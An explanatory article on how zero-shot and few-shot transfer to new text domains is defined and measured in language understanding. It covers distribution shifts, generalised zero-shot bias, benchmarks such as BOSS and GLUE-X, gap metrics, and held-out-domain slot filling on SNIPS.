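# Zero-shot and few-shot transfer to new domains in language understanding: how it is measured and what it delivers

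## What counts as a new domain, and what zero-shot and few-shot mean

Language-understanding systems sort text into categories or extract information from it, for example by deciding whether a review is favourable or working out what a caller wants to book. Researchers call a kind of text a domain, and they speak of transfer when a system built from text in one domain works on another. Transfer is zero-shot if the system gets no labelled examples from the new domain and few-shot if it gets a handful. However, papers use both terms in several incompatible ways, which can change what a score means.

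A sentiment classifier is a program that marks a text as positive or negative. Its developers might train it on labelled data, such as Amazon reviews that each come with the right answer, perhaps taken from the star rating. If a phone maker then runs the classifier on unlabelled tweets to learn what people on Twitter think of its products, reviews are the seen domain and tweets are the unseen domain.

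Such a classifier usually starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language by predicting words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, using labelled examples of one task. This usually takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). That paper presented GPT-3, a large general-purpose model, and used it to test prompting, which needs far fewer examples. The user writes an instruction, and perhaps a few worked examples, into the model's input, and the weights don't change.

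Measuring how well the classifier does on tweets still requires a few labeled tweets, used only for testing. Suppose there are 100 of them, 80 negative and 20 positive. The classifier calls 90 negative and 10 positive, and 5 of those 10 are actually positive. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80%, which is no better than a program that calls every tweet negative.

Precision and recall show the problem. Precision is the share of the items a system assigns to a category that belong there, and recall is the share of the items belonging there that the system finds. For "positive", precision is 5 out of 10 and recall is 5 out of 20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), which stays close to the lower number. It is 0.33 for "positive" and 0.88 for "negative". Macro F1 averages the categories with equal weight and gives 0.61, against 0.44 for the program that always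 answers "negative". Siddique, Jamour and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Zero-shot Intent Detection via Commonsense Knowledge*, instead weight each category by its number of test items, which would raise the figure to 0.77 on these tweets.

If the same classifier scored a macro F1 of 0.90 on reviews held back from training, the transfer gap would be 0.90 − 0.61 = 0.29. The held-back reviews are in-distribution test data because they come from the same pool as the training data, and the tweets are out-of-distribution.

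### What changes from one domain to another

In the usual notation, X is a text and Y is its label. P(X) is how likely each text is to appear, P(Y) is how common each label is, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is given the text. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, start from the identity P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X), P(Y|X) or both can differ between training and test data.

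The most obvious change in a new domain is the text itself. Tweets are short and full of slang, and according to Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, they tend to convey sentiment through emotion more than film reviews do. The change is a covariate shift if P(X), the distribution of texts, changes while P(Y|X) stays the same, meaning that a careful reader would still give any particular text the same label. The task is unchanged, so a system that has really learned it should be able to handle the new text.

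The frequency of categories can change too, and this does damage even if people praise and complain in exactly the same words as before. Suppose the phrase "can't believe it" occurs in 2% of positive texts and 1% of negative ones, in both domains. If 80% of reviews are positive, a review containing the phrase is positive with probability (0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.01), about 0.89. If only 20% of tweets are positive, the same calculation gives 0.33, and the better guess is now "negative". A classifier fitted to reviews will go on guessing "positive". (So a change in P(Y) alone has changed P(Y|X) as well. The kinds of shift are less separate than a list makes them look.)

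The set of categories can also change. The phone maker may want "neutral" as a third answer, or may care about anger and disappointment instead. A classifier with two outputs cannot give a third, however accurate it is on tweets, unless it is designed to accept a description of the new category.

Finally, the rules for labelling may differ. One team of annotators may label a tweet that reports bad news without comment as negative and another as neutral. Sometimes the domain reverses the answer. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. A model that sees only those three words cannot label both uses correctly. One remedy is to state the domain in the input, so that the two texts differ.

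Papers don't name these shifts consistently. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y) where P(X|Y) stays fixed, and "concept shift" for a change in P(Y|X). Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), so two papers that report results on label shift may have studied different things.

A real change of domain tends to bring several shifts at once. Hupkes and colleagues observe that researchers commonly treat a change of domain as a covariate shift, but acknowledge that the labelling may change along with the text. Researchers cannot tell from a lower score on tweets how much of the loss to attribute to slang, to a different balance of categories or to annotators following different instructions. Hupkes and colleagues also have a separate class, "assumed shift", for studies in which nobody checked that the training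 and test data differ in the way claimed. Many tests of large general-purpose models fall into this class, since the models' training data are often not public and may contain the test.

### Why there is no agreed definition of a domain

According to *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020), a domain in practice is usually a set of texts with the same topic, genre or source, though the paper itself defines domain by topic alone. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls "domain" an overloaded term and points out that texts also vary with the writer's background, the medium and the type of sentence. *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP* (2020) proposes the term "varieties" instead, treating any collection of texts as a sample from a space with many dimensions, some of them unknown.

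The proposal has merit, but it is hard to run experiments in a space with unknown dimensions. Source is easier to use because every collection comes with a record of where its texts came from, so most datasets that claim several domains have several sources or several topics. But source may matter little by itself. A survey of machine translation, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), separates provenance (its word for source) from topic and genre, and warns that knowing the provenance may not help a system unless it goes together with topic or genre.

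People can often identify a text's genre by reading it, and they do so more reliably from five sentences than from one. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had twelve paid annotators label 9,124 English sentences from eleven types of source, including fiction, interviews, textbooks and video blogs. Some annotators saw single sentences and others saw blocks of five, and three people labelled each item for genre and topic. The majority's choice of genre matched the true source for 68% of sentences and 81% of blocks. Agreement between annotators on genre, measured with Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 for sentences and 0.66 for blocks. For ten broad topics it was 0.52 either way, and for a hundred narrower topics it fell to 0.42 for sentences and 0.38 for blocks.

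Some of this comes from a lack of context. All three annotators understandably took "Is that all that's left?" for conversation, when it came from a work of fiction. But even with five sentences, people kept confusing academic writing, biographies and textbooks. This matters for tests of transfer, because a paper would describe a system trained on academic papers as facing an "unseen domain" whether it was tested on textbooks or on transcribed conversation. The textbooks are an unseen source, but human readers could not tell many of their passages from academic writing. Transcribed conversation is a much larger change.

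### Four uses of "zero-shot"

With reviews and tweets, "zero-shot" means an unseen domain with known categories. The classifier has learned what positive and negative are, from other text.

In much of the research, a new domain means new categories. Siddique and colleagues study intent detection, the step at which a voice assistant decides that "Wake me up tomorrow at 10 AM" is a request to set an alarm. Developers add functions after release, and although the style of the requests may be entirely familiar, the assistant has to recognise intents it has no training examples for, from little more than a name such as "FindRestaurant".

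A stricter use of "zero-shot" requires an unseen task. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, distinguish two tests. In the "label-partially-unseen" test, the system trains on some of a task's labels and has to choose among all of them. In the "label-fully-unseen" test, it gets no labelled data for the task, though it may have learned from other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trace the idea to Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, who called it "dataless classification" and reasoned that people can file documents under named headings without training because they know what the names mean. Chang and colleagues' program placed texts and category names in a common space of concepts and picked the name closest to each text.

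For users of large language models, "zero-shot" mostly refers to the prompt. Brown and colleagues call a test zero-shot if the prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples, one-shot if it contains one example, and few-shot if it contains as many as will fit, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3. In a footnote, they call the older phrase "zero-shot transfer" potentially ambiguous because people had used it for models that did get examples in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few. Brown and colleagues also note that a bare instruction can be "unfairly hard", since even a person may not know what form of answer the questioner wants. Examples in a prompt can teach the annotation rules as much as the subject, so a poor zero-shot score may reflect a misunderstanding of the format.

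"Few-shot" has a similar double life. In Brown and colleagues' sense the examples sit in the prompt and no weights change. In much other work the researchers fine-tune on them. Counting differs as well. In classification, "5-shot" usually means five examples of each category, which makes fifty labelled texts for a ten-way task, while five examples in a prompt may be five in all. (Which five also matters.)

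These uses clash most clearly in work on booking assistants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling*, study dialogue state tracking, in which a system records at every turn what the user has asked for, such as a cheap hotel in the north for four nights. They state that "shot" has two meanings in their paper. In "zero-shot prompting" it counts the examples in the prompt, and in "zero-shot dialogue state tracking" it counts examples from the test domain in the training data. Their table of zero-shot results therefore includes open chat models that were given five example conversations, which the researchers had picked by hand for each domain. A footnote to the table marks a rival system as "not strictly zero-shot" because it needs data from the test domain to train the component that selects its examples.

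Training a model on labelled conversations from a new domain is different from only including them in its prompt, but the difference matters little to a company that has none, since it would have to produce some either way. Li and colleagues also found that the open models did much better with examples than without. Zero-shot transfer means using no labelled examples from the new domain, so the rows that used them are few-shot results.

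The table below lists what researchers deliberately gave each system. It leaves out anything a model may have picked up from the web in pretraining.

| System and test | Training examples from the test domain | Training examples of the test categories | Training on the task | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review classifier on tweets, same labels | none | yes | yes | no prompt |
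| Siddique and colleagues' detector on new intents | yes, for other intents | none | yes | no prompt |
| Yin and colleagues' classifier, fully unseen labels | none | none | none | no prompt |
| GPT-3 with an instruction only | none | none | none | none |
| Open chat models in Li and colleagues' table | none | none | none | five |

Every row has appeared in the literature under the name "zero-shot", or could have.

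### Testing on seen and unseen categories together

When the categories are new, results can also change greatly depending on whether the test includes the seen categories. In the conventional zero-shot test, every item belongs to an unseen category, and the system chooses only among the unseen categories. In the generalised zero-shot test, an item may belong to a seen or an unseen category, and the system has to choose among all of them. A working voice assistant always faces the generalised version, because nobody tells it beforehand that the next request will be for one of the new functions.

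*An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition* (Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues, 2016) tested five methods on photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The training data included labelled pictures of 40 kinds and described the other 10 only through lists of attributes. The best method's accuracy on the unseen animals was 73.4% when it chose among only those 10, but 0.4% when it chose among all 50. Its accuracy on the seen animals stayed at 81.0%. On bird species, the same method's accuracy on unseen classes fell less, from 54.4% to 13.2%.

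A shorter list of candidates is part of the explanation. SNIPS is a collection of requests with seven intents. If a test holds out two of them, blind guessing succeeds half the time when only those two are offered and one time in seven when all seven are. The larger part is a bias in the scores. The system computes a score for each category and answers with the highest. The scorers for seen categories were trained on real examples, but none from unseen categories, so they have not learned to give such items a low score. As a result, a seen category scores highest almost regardless of the picture. The conventional test hides this bias by removing the seen categories from the list. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) also objects that telling a system that an item belongs to an unseen class is itself extra supervision.

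Chao and colleagues address this by subtracting a constant from the score of every seen category. A large constant reproduces the conventional test, and a very negative one rules out unseen categories. Values in between trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other, so a single average can mislead. For the animals, the plain mean of 81.0 and 0.4 is 40.7, which looks respectable. *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning* (2018) instead reports the harmonic mean, which is 0.8 for the same pair.

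Text classifiers show the same bias, though less severely in the one direct comparison here. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a widely used pretrained model, on five of ten Yahoo question topics and let it choose among all ten. It got 72.6% right on the topics it had trained on and 44.3% on the rest. With the two halves swapped, the figures were 80.6% and 34.9%. For intents, Siddique and colleagues added a separate classifier that first guesses whether a request is of an old or a new kind, and found that this step also improved earlier systems. *A statistical approach to bias in zero-shot learning* (2026), on recognising handwritten words, still describes a persistent bias towards seen classes in existing methods.

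## Testing on a text source that training did not include

The oldest test of transfer needs only two datasets that share a task and a set of categories but draw their text from different sources. Researchers train a system on one dataset, score it on held-out items from that dataset, and then score the same system, unchanged, on the other. For example, they might train a classifier on reviews and then test it on tweets. The test is easy to run because the datasets already exist. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of the second source, since every system looks robust if that source closely resembles the first and broken if it is very difficult.

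### The first multi-source tests

In 2007 John Blitzer, Mark Dredze and Fernando Pereira released Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Training on one product type and testing on another gives twelve train-test pairs. The website and the star-rating system stay the same, so most of the change is in vocabulary. For example, "leaking" is a complaint about a kettle but rarely comes up in a book review. Blitzer and his co-authors compared each transferred classifier with one trained on the target product type, which separates the accuracy lost in transfer from the difficulty of the target reviews.

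MultiNLI, from 2018, applied the idea to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Its premises come from ten genres, and only five of them appear in the training data (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024, *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*). The "matched" test set draws on those five, which include fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The "mismatched" set draws on the other five, which include fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation.

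Models score nearly the same on MultiNLI's matched genres, which appear in training, as on its mismatched genres, which do not. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, trained two small models on between 5,000 and 50,000 MultiNLI examples. In nine of the ten comparisons, accuracy was slightly higher on the mismatched genres. Although the genres differ, annotators produced all the hypotheses in the same way, by reading a premise and writing a sentence to fit each label. A model that has learned the annotators' writing habits keeps that advantage whatever the premise is about.

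The MRQA shared task, a 2019 competition, did the same for reading comprehension, where a system answers a question by picking out a span of a given passage. Its organisers converted 18 question-answering datasets to one format and released six for training and six for development. They hid the other six until the final evaluation so that no team could tune its system to them.

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) kept the training data for eight tasks from GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks, and added 15 test sets from other sources. All the fine-tuned models did worse on the new sources, losing about 20% of their original score on average. The best, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62.

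Yang and colleagues also tested people. Annotators read the instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each new source. Their average score fell too, from 87.10 on the original data to 80.14 on the new sources. This suggests that the new test sets are somewhat harder or more ambiguous for anyone, so part of the models' loss is not a failure to transfer. People led ELECTRA-large by 5.5 points on the new sources, but the lead falls to 3.3 points without one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. On that task people scored 58.98 and the model 37.85, on a scale where guessing scores about zero. On sentiment the model was ahead, at 94.67 against 92.36.

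### How BOSS chose its test sets

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that earlier researchers had picked datasets by habit and popularity. Researchers often paired IMDb with SST, both of which consist of film reviews. Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark, BOSS, with explicit rules for selecting datasets.

The training dataset has to be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task and not just the quirks of one collection. The test datasets have to differ from it and from each other, with no more than one per text source. They also have to be hard. To check this, the researchers trained a model on the chosen training set and scored it on every candidate. Where several candidates remained, they preferred the one with the largest drop in score.

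To measure how different two datasets are, they used SimCSE, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings pointing in similar directions. They averaged the embeddings in each dataset and multiplied the cosine of the angle between the two averages by 100, so identical datasets score 100. IMDb and SST score 84.62, and Amazon reviews and SemEval tweets score 24.74.

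An average of embeddings mostly reflects subject matter. IMDb and SST are near neighbours because both are about films, even though IMDb reviews are about 230 words long and SST items about 19. Cosine similarity also does not account for labels, so two datasets that define "neutral" quite differently can be close together.

For sentiment, Yuan and colleagues used seven datasets. They excluded any released before the 2010s, including the 2007 Amazon reviews, because they considered those largely solved. For training, they chose a later Amazon collection that covers 29 product categories, and kept only reviews with one, three or five stars to represent negative, neutral and positive sentiment. They fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained model with about 740 million weights, on these reviews and tested it on all seven datasets.

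| Test set | Text | Categories | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (held-back) | product reviews | 3 | 100 | 90.94 |
| DSC | product reviews | 2 | 86.02 | 95.63 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 2 | 36.67 | 92.69 |
| Yelp | business reviews | 3 | 49.22 | 89.25 |
| SST | sentences from film reviews | 3 | 33.70 | 75.16 |
| SemEval | tweets | 3 | 24.74 | 49.90 |
| DynaSent | sentences chosen or written to fool models | 3 | 57.30 | 47.38 |

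The model scored higher on IMDb (92.69) than on its own held-back Amazon reviews (90.94), but this negative transfer gap shows little about transfer from products to films because IMDb has no neutral reviews. If a classifier is right on 95% of positive and negative reviews and 83% of neutral ones, with equal numbers of each, its three-way accuracy is 91%. Removing the neutral reviews raises it to 95% without any change in the classifier. The actual model lost almost 16 points on SST, which is also about films.

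The neutral category probably also explains some of the trouble with tweets. In the Amazon data, "neutral" means three stars, typically a review with some praise and some complaint, while a neutral tweet often expresses no opinion. The labelling rules therefore change along with the text.

Similarity predicts the scores fairly well except for DynaSent, which is closer to Amazon than Yelp is but has the lowest accuracy. People selected or wrote its sentences to be hard, so the low accuracy is not due to an unfamiliar source. BOSS includes a deliberately difficult set for four of its five tasks. Yuan and colleagues kept three of these as exceptions to their rule against sets too similar to the training data. Two of them, AdvCivil and AdvQA, score above 95 for similarity because their creators started from the same texts as the training sets. The third, WANLI, is a set of inference problems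 written largely by a language model, and it scores 85.23 for similarity to MultiNLI. They dropped SNLI, another inference set, as too similar, although it scores only 47.42. The fine-tuned model got 87.32% right on SNLI and 63.32% on WANLI.

The benchmark's mean drop also depends on the decision to choose the hardest test sets. The table below compares the mean drop on the three chosen sets with the mean drop on all the candidates that Yuan and colleagues tried. Scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1 for the others. Named-entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text.

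| Task | Training set and score | Chosen test sets and scores | Mean drop, chosen sets | Mean drop, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon 90.94 | DynaSent 47.38, SemEval 49.90, SST 75.16 | 33.5 | 15.9 |
| Toxic comments | Civil Comments 87.15 | AdvCivil 57.47, Implicit Hate 63.77, ToxiGen 68.83 | 23.8 | 14.9 |
| Language inference | MultiNLI 89.40 | ANLI 36.19, ContractNLI 37.06, WANLI 63.32 | 43.9 | 26.5 |
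| Named entities | Few-NERD 79.89 | CoNLL 69.10, E-NER 48.01, WNUT 45.45 | 25.7 | 22.6 |
| Question answering | SQuAD 93.14 | AdvQA 51.19, NewsQA 63.77, SearchQA 37.47 | 42.3 | 28.4 |

Hard sets make sense for a benchmark that should stay useful for some years. They are a bad basis for guessing how much a classifier will lose on the next source it meets. For sentiment, the selected figure is more than double the other one. (The candidates aren't a random sample of the world's text either, and some have only two categories, so the last column is a rough guide.)

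### How the two scores move together

A model that improves on its training source does not always improve on others. To study this, Yuan and colleagues produced models of varying quality by changing model size, training length, the number of training examples and the share of trainable weights. They then plotted each model's score on the unseen source against its score on the seen one.

For sentiment, named entities and most of the toxicity sets, a model's score on the unseen source rises roughly linearly with its score on the seen source, usually with a slope below 1. If the slope is 0.6 and the line passes through the origin, a model scoring 70 on the seen source scores 42 on the unseen one, and a model scoring 80 scores 48. The better model does better on both sources, but the gap between its two scores is 32 points instead of 28.

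In question answering, plotting scores on other text sources against scores on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, gives a line with a bend. Gains on SQuAD bring little improvement elsewhere until the bend, after which small further gains bring large ones. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts specific to the training set and later learn the task itself.

In language inference, as accuracy on MultiNLI rises, accuracy on the unseen datasets first falls and then recovers. The researchers again attribute this to a shortcut, in this case word overlap. "The senator thanked the banker" and "The banker thanked the senator" contain the same words, but neither implies the other. A partly trained model that treats overlap as a sign of implication becomes more accurate on MultiNLI, where the rule often works, and less accurate on datasets where it doesn't.

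In one pair of datasets, models that did better on the training source, Civil Comments, consistently did worse on AdvCivil, which consists of comments from that source with added typos and distracting sentences. Yang and colleagues also found one inverse relation, on a small paraphrase dataset, but in their other tasks, scores on the training source and the new source rose together.

The exact shapes are not very reliable, because Yuan and colleagues removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines. For sentiment, they fitted two lines, a shallow one for small models and a steeper one for larger models, but classified the result as "linear".

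### Fine-tuned and prompted models on BOSS

Yuan and colleagues also ran general-purpose models on the same test sets, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, both long since superseded. With an instruction and no examples, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 85.63 on Amazon, 77.04 on SST, 74.46 on DynaSent and 68.33 on SemEval. The fine-tuned T5 scored higher on Amazon but lower on the other three, with a gap of 27 points on DynaSent.

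These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the fine-tuned model's loss comes from the change in text source. gpt-3.5-turbo was not fine-tuned on Amazon examples, so its loss of 11 points between Amazon and DynaSent mostly reflects how much harder DynaSent is. The fine-tuned model lost 44 points, which suggests that about 32 of them come from training on a different source. The estimate is shaky because DynaSent was designed to be hard for fine-tuned classifiers in particular, and gpt-3.5-turbo may have been pretrained on some of these datasets.

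Across the benchmark, text-davinci-003 with only an instruction beat the fine-tuned models on 9 of the 15 unseen sets and lost on all five training sources. It did badly on named entity recognition, where it lost to the fine-tuned model on every unseen source too. That task requires exact agreement with a labelling scheme, such as whether a film title counts as a name, and an instruction conveys the scheme less well than 130,000 labelled sentences.

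Examples in the prompt had mixed effects. On SemEval, text-davinci-003 scored 66.86 without examples, 68.88 with examples from Amazon and 65.14 with tweets from the SemEval training data. On NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 47.68 without examples, 50.37 with SQuAD examples and 56.63 with NewsQA examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that question-answering datasets differ in item length and question style, so examples from the same dataset as the test questions give a model more precise instructions.

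They also tried five published techniques for making fine-tuned models more robust. Only FreeLB, which trains on slightly altered inputs, helped on more than half of the datasets, usually by less than three points. An ensemble method raised accuracy on tweets to 54.98 but lowered it on Amazon to 50.72.

### Source shifts that have stopped being hard

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, examined which of the field's usual tests still exposed weaknesses in models. They recorded the training and test datasets used in 177 computational-linguistics papers from 2020 to 2022, then kept 13 popular training sets, which left 101 train-test splits. They fine-tuned 19 models, ranging from 60 million to 13 billion weights, on each training set.

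A split was judged no longer useful if at least one model scored above 90% on the training source and lost no more than three points on the new one. Fourteen train-test pairs met that standard, most of them with a small model. After training on the film reviews of SST-2, T5-11B, the largest T5 model, scored 95.99% on SST-2, 97.45% on Yelp and 95.73% on Amazon. Models trained on MultiNLI also did well on the mismatched genres and on SNLI, but not on DNLI, a set of inference problems made from dialogue.

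SST-2 and its companions cover product, film and business reviews, as BOSS does, but they have two categories and BOSS has three. The ability to tell praise from complaint seems to transfer almost perfectly between review sites, but the ability to recognise neutral text transfers much less well. This may be due to the definition of "neutral" as much as to the model.

Scores on other tasks still fell sharply, including on almost every split for claim verification (judging whether evidence supports a claim) and paraphrase identification. The best accuracy on PAWS-QQP, which contains pairs of questions that share most of their words but may differ in meaning, was 50.9%, about 42 points below the same model's score on its training source. In reading comprehension, no model scored an F1 of 90 on both its training source and new sources. The best scores were 66.6 on NewsQA and 66.5 on Natural Questions,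 which consists of real Google queries, and both were about 25 points lower than on the training source.

BOSS keeps the hardest test sets, whereas Gupta and colleagues rely on the best of their 19 models and drop a split if even one model passes it. Someone who has fine-tuned a single model can't assume that it is the one that passes. Gupta and colleagues were careful to pick each model's learning rate by its loss on the training data, without looking at the new sources. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, warn that choosing between versions of a model by their scores on the test source leaks information about that source into training.

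### Measuring the size of a gap

Let S be a model's score on the seen source and U its score on the unseen one. The transfer gap defined earlier is the absolute drop, S − U. The relative drop is (S − U) / S, and Yang and colleagues rank models by it. A third measure, which Taori and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2020, accounts for the fact that the two scores usually rise together. They fit a line β through the scores of many ordinary models, so that β(S) is the unseen-source score typical of a model scoring S. They then report U − β(S), which is positive when a model transfers better than is typical for its seen-source score.

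Four of the models in GLUE-X illustrate why the choice matters. Yang and colleagues list averages for 19 fine-tuned models, and the least-squares line through all 19 is β(S) = 67.2 + 1.2 × (S − 84.0).

| Model | S (GLUE) | U (GLUE-X) | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 | 16.3% | +1.2 |
| T5-small | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.92 | 18.6% | +2.6 |
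| ELECTRA-base | 85.92 | 67.78 | 18.14 | 21.1% | −1.7 |
| GPT-2 | 79.30 | 61.16 | 18.14 | 22.9% | −0.4 |

ELECTRA-base and GPT-2 lost the same number of points, but GPT-2 started lower, so it is less robust by relative drop. Distance from the line reverses this order because weaker models tend to lose more points on GLUE-X. GPT-2's loss is about normal for its level, while ELECTRA-base's is larger than normal. T5-small is the most robust of the four by distance from the line, although its score on the new sources is nine points below ELECTRA-large's. U is the relevant score for a company that needs a classifier for a new source. Distance from the line helps researchers tell whether a training method improves transfer in particular or makes models better overall.

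The relative drop treats zero as the worst possible score. A two-way classifier that falls from 90% to 60% has a relative drop of 33%, but guessing would get 50%, so it has lost 30 of its 40 points above guessing, or 75%. In 2007, Blitzer and his co-authors compared the transferred model with one trained on the new source. None of the three measures does this, so a poor result on any of them could mean that the model transfers badly or that the test set is hard for every model.

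Results on several unseen sources can be combined by averaging them or by reporting the worst one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) defines the goal as the model whose largest expected loss on any source is as small as possible, which corresponds to the worst-source score. BOSS's sentiment model scores 47.38 on its worst source, against an average of 57.48 over the three chosen sets. The worst-source score suits settings where failure on one group of users is unacceptable, but a single badly labelled dataset can distort it.

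### Source shift in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies find a similar division between tasks. Kannangara and Dutta studied distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Their student, a 71-million-weight version of DeBERTa, scored 92.73% on SST-2 and 91.39% on Yelp, both sentiment tests, after standard distillation. On named entities its F1 fell from 92.18 on news to 47.84 on social media posts, and on question answering its score fell from 70.64 on SQuAD to 28.23 on Natural Questions.

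To reduce the gap, Kannangara and Dutta had another language model paraphrase every training item in several styles, and gave more weight to items on which the teacher's answer stayed the same. F1 rose to 52.06 on Natural Questions, the unseen source, but fell to 51.40 on SQuAD, the seen one. The transfer gap shrank from 42 points to slightly below zero, and nearly half of that change came from the lower SQuAD score. The gap alone would hide this loss, so results tables should include both scores. Kannangara and Dutta report both, along with the spread between training runs, which can be large. One student's accuracy on a set of customer reviews was 74.57%, with a standard deviation of 10.66.

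*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, an ordinary pretrained model, matched or beat specialised detectors when the test data came from the benchmark it had trained on. It was then trained with each of ten domains left out in turn and tested on the missing one. It fell well short of its usual performance in all ten rounds. A different benchmark, where both the subjects and the models that generated the text may be new, was a harder test.

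The detector was also almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. For 99.4% of 10,000 texts from the left-out domains, it gave one label or the other a probability of at least 0.95. Yu and colleagues describe a method that estimates a model's score on an unlabelled new source from the model's own confidence. For this detector, that method would have wrongly predicted near-perfect accuracy.

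Training on more sources has had mixed results. It helps, but it doesn't make up for the missing source, and models that were already strong gain less. Hosseini and colleagues had language models write about 685,000 inference examples in 38 domains, from recipes to legal documents, and trained on those instead of on MultiNLI. Over 11 tasks that none of the training sets covered, the smallest T5 model scored around 7% higher than it did with the best alternative training set, and the largest around 2% higher. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* found that pooling benchmarks did not remove the loss on unseen sources.

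Pooling can even add a problem when one source supplies most of the positive examples, because a classifier can then score well by recognising the source. For example, if one of two hospitals treats most of the patients with a given disease, a classifier trained on notes from both can use that hospital's house style to predict the disease, and then fail at a third hospital. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) is a software library for testing and training text classifiers under this kind of shift, which its developers call confounding by provenance.

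Much deployed software routinely runs on text from a source that its training did not include. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives the example of programs that detect personal data, which developers train on general text and customers run on medical, financial and legal records. Testing on an unseen source is hard to do with general-purpose models, because nobody can name the source they were trained on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes one way around this, which is to measure, without labelled data, how far users' prompts drift over the life of a system.

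## Holding out one domain of a dialogue system

When a booking assistant gains a new service, both the text and the categories change. People ask about taxis instead of hotels, and the assistant has to extract a destination instead of a number of nights. Researchers simulate this by removing one service from a dialogue dataset, training a system on the rest and testing it on the removed service.

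Slot filling, the simpler form of the task, deals with one request at a time. From "Book a table for four in Leeds on Friday", a system should extract people = four, city = Leeds and day = Friday. Dialogue state tracking covers a whole conversation. Suppose a caller asks for a cheap hotel in the north of the city, and the assistant suggests Larch House. The caller says "Fine, four nights from Friday", and later adds "I'll need a taxi from there to the station at nine." After the caller's first message, the state is hotel price range = cheap and hotel area = north. The second message adds the hotel's name, the day and the length of stay, and the third adds the taxi's departure point, destination and leaving time. The caller never said the hotel's name, and the system has to work out where "there" is. Handling references and omissions like these is part of what tracking adds to slot filling,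 according to *ESAinsTOD* (2026).

### Slot filling on SNIPS

SNIPS, the collection of voice-assistant requests, has 39 slots spread over seven intents, such as playing music, rating a book and asking about the weather. Slot-filling researchers usually treat each intent as a domain. They train on six, test on the seventh and repeat until they have tested on every domain. They score the results with F1, counting an extracted slot as correct only if both its words and its name are right.

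Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge to Target Domain by Prototypical Contrastive Learning and Label Confusion*, used a system that first marks every phrase that might fill some slot, then picks a slot for each phrase by comparing it with the slot names. With no training examples from the held-out domain, the system averaged an F1 of 42.8, ranging from 59.2 for adding songs to a playlist to 27.2 for finding film screenings. Adding 50 labelled requests from that domain to the training data raised the average to 78.6.

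Even the zero-shot runs used some labelled target data. Wang and colleagues set aside 500 labelled requests from the held-out domain for validation and stopped training early, presumably when the score on those requests stopped improving. If so, this is the kind of leak that Yu and colleagues warn about, and it involves ten times as many labelled requests as the few-shot runs added.

Most of the held-out domains share slots with the training domains. For example, weather requests and restaurant bookings can both mention a city. Wang and colleagues' system scored 51.7 on slots that also occurred in training and 17.4 on slots that did not. After training on the 50 target requests, it scored 79.0 and 76.6 respectively. The unseen slots were therefore not much harder in themselves, and the system mainly lacked examples of them.

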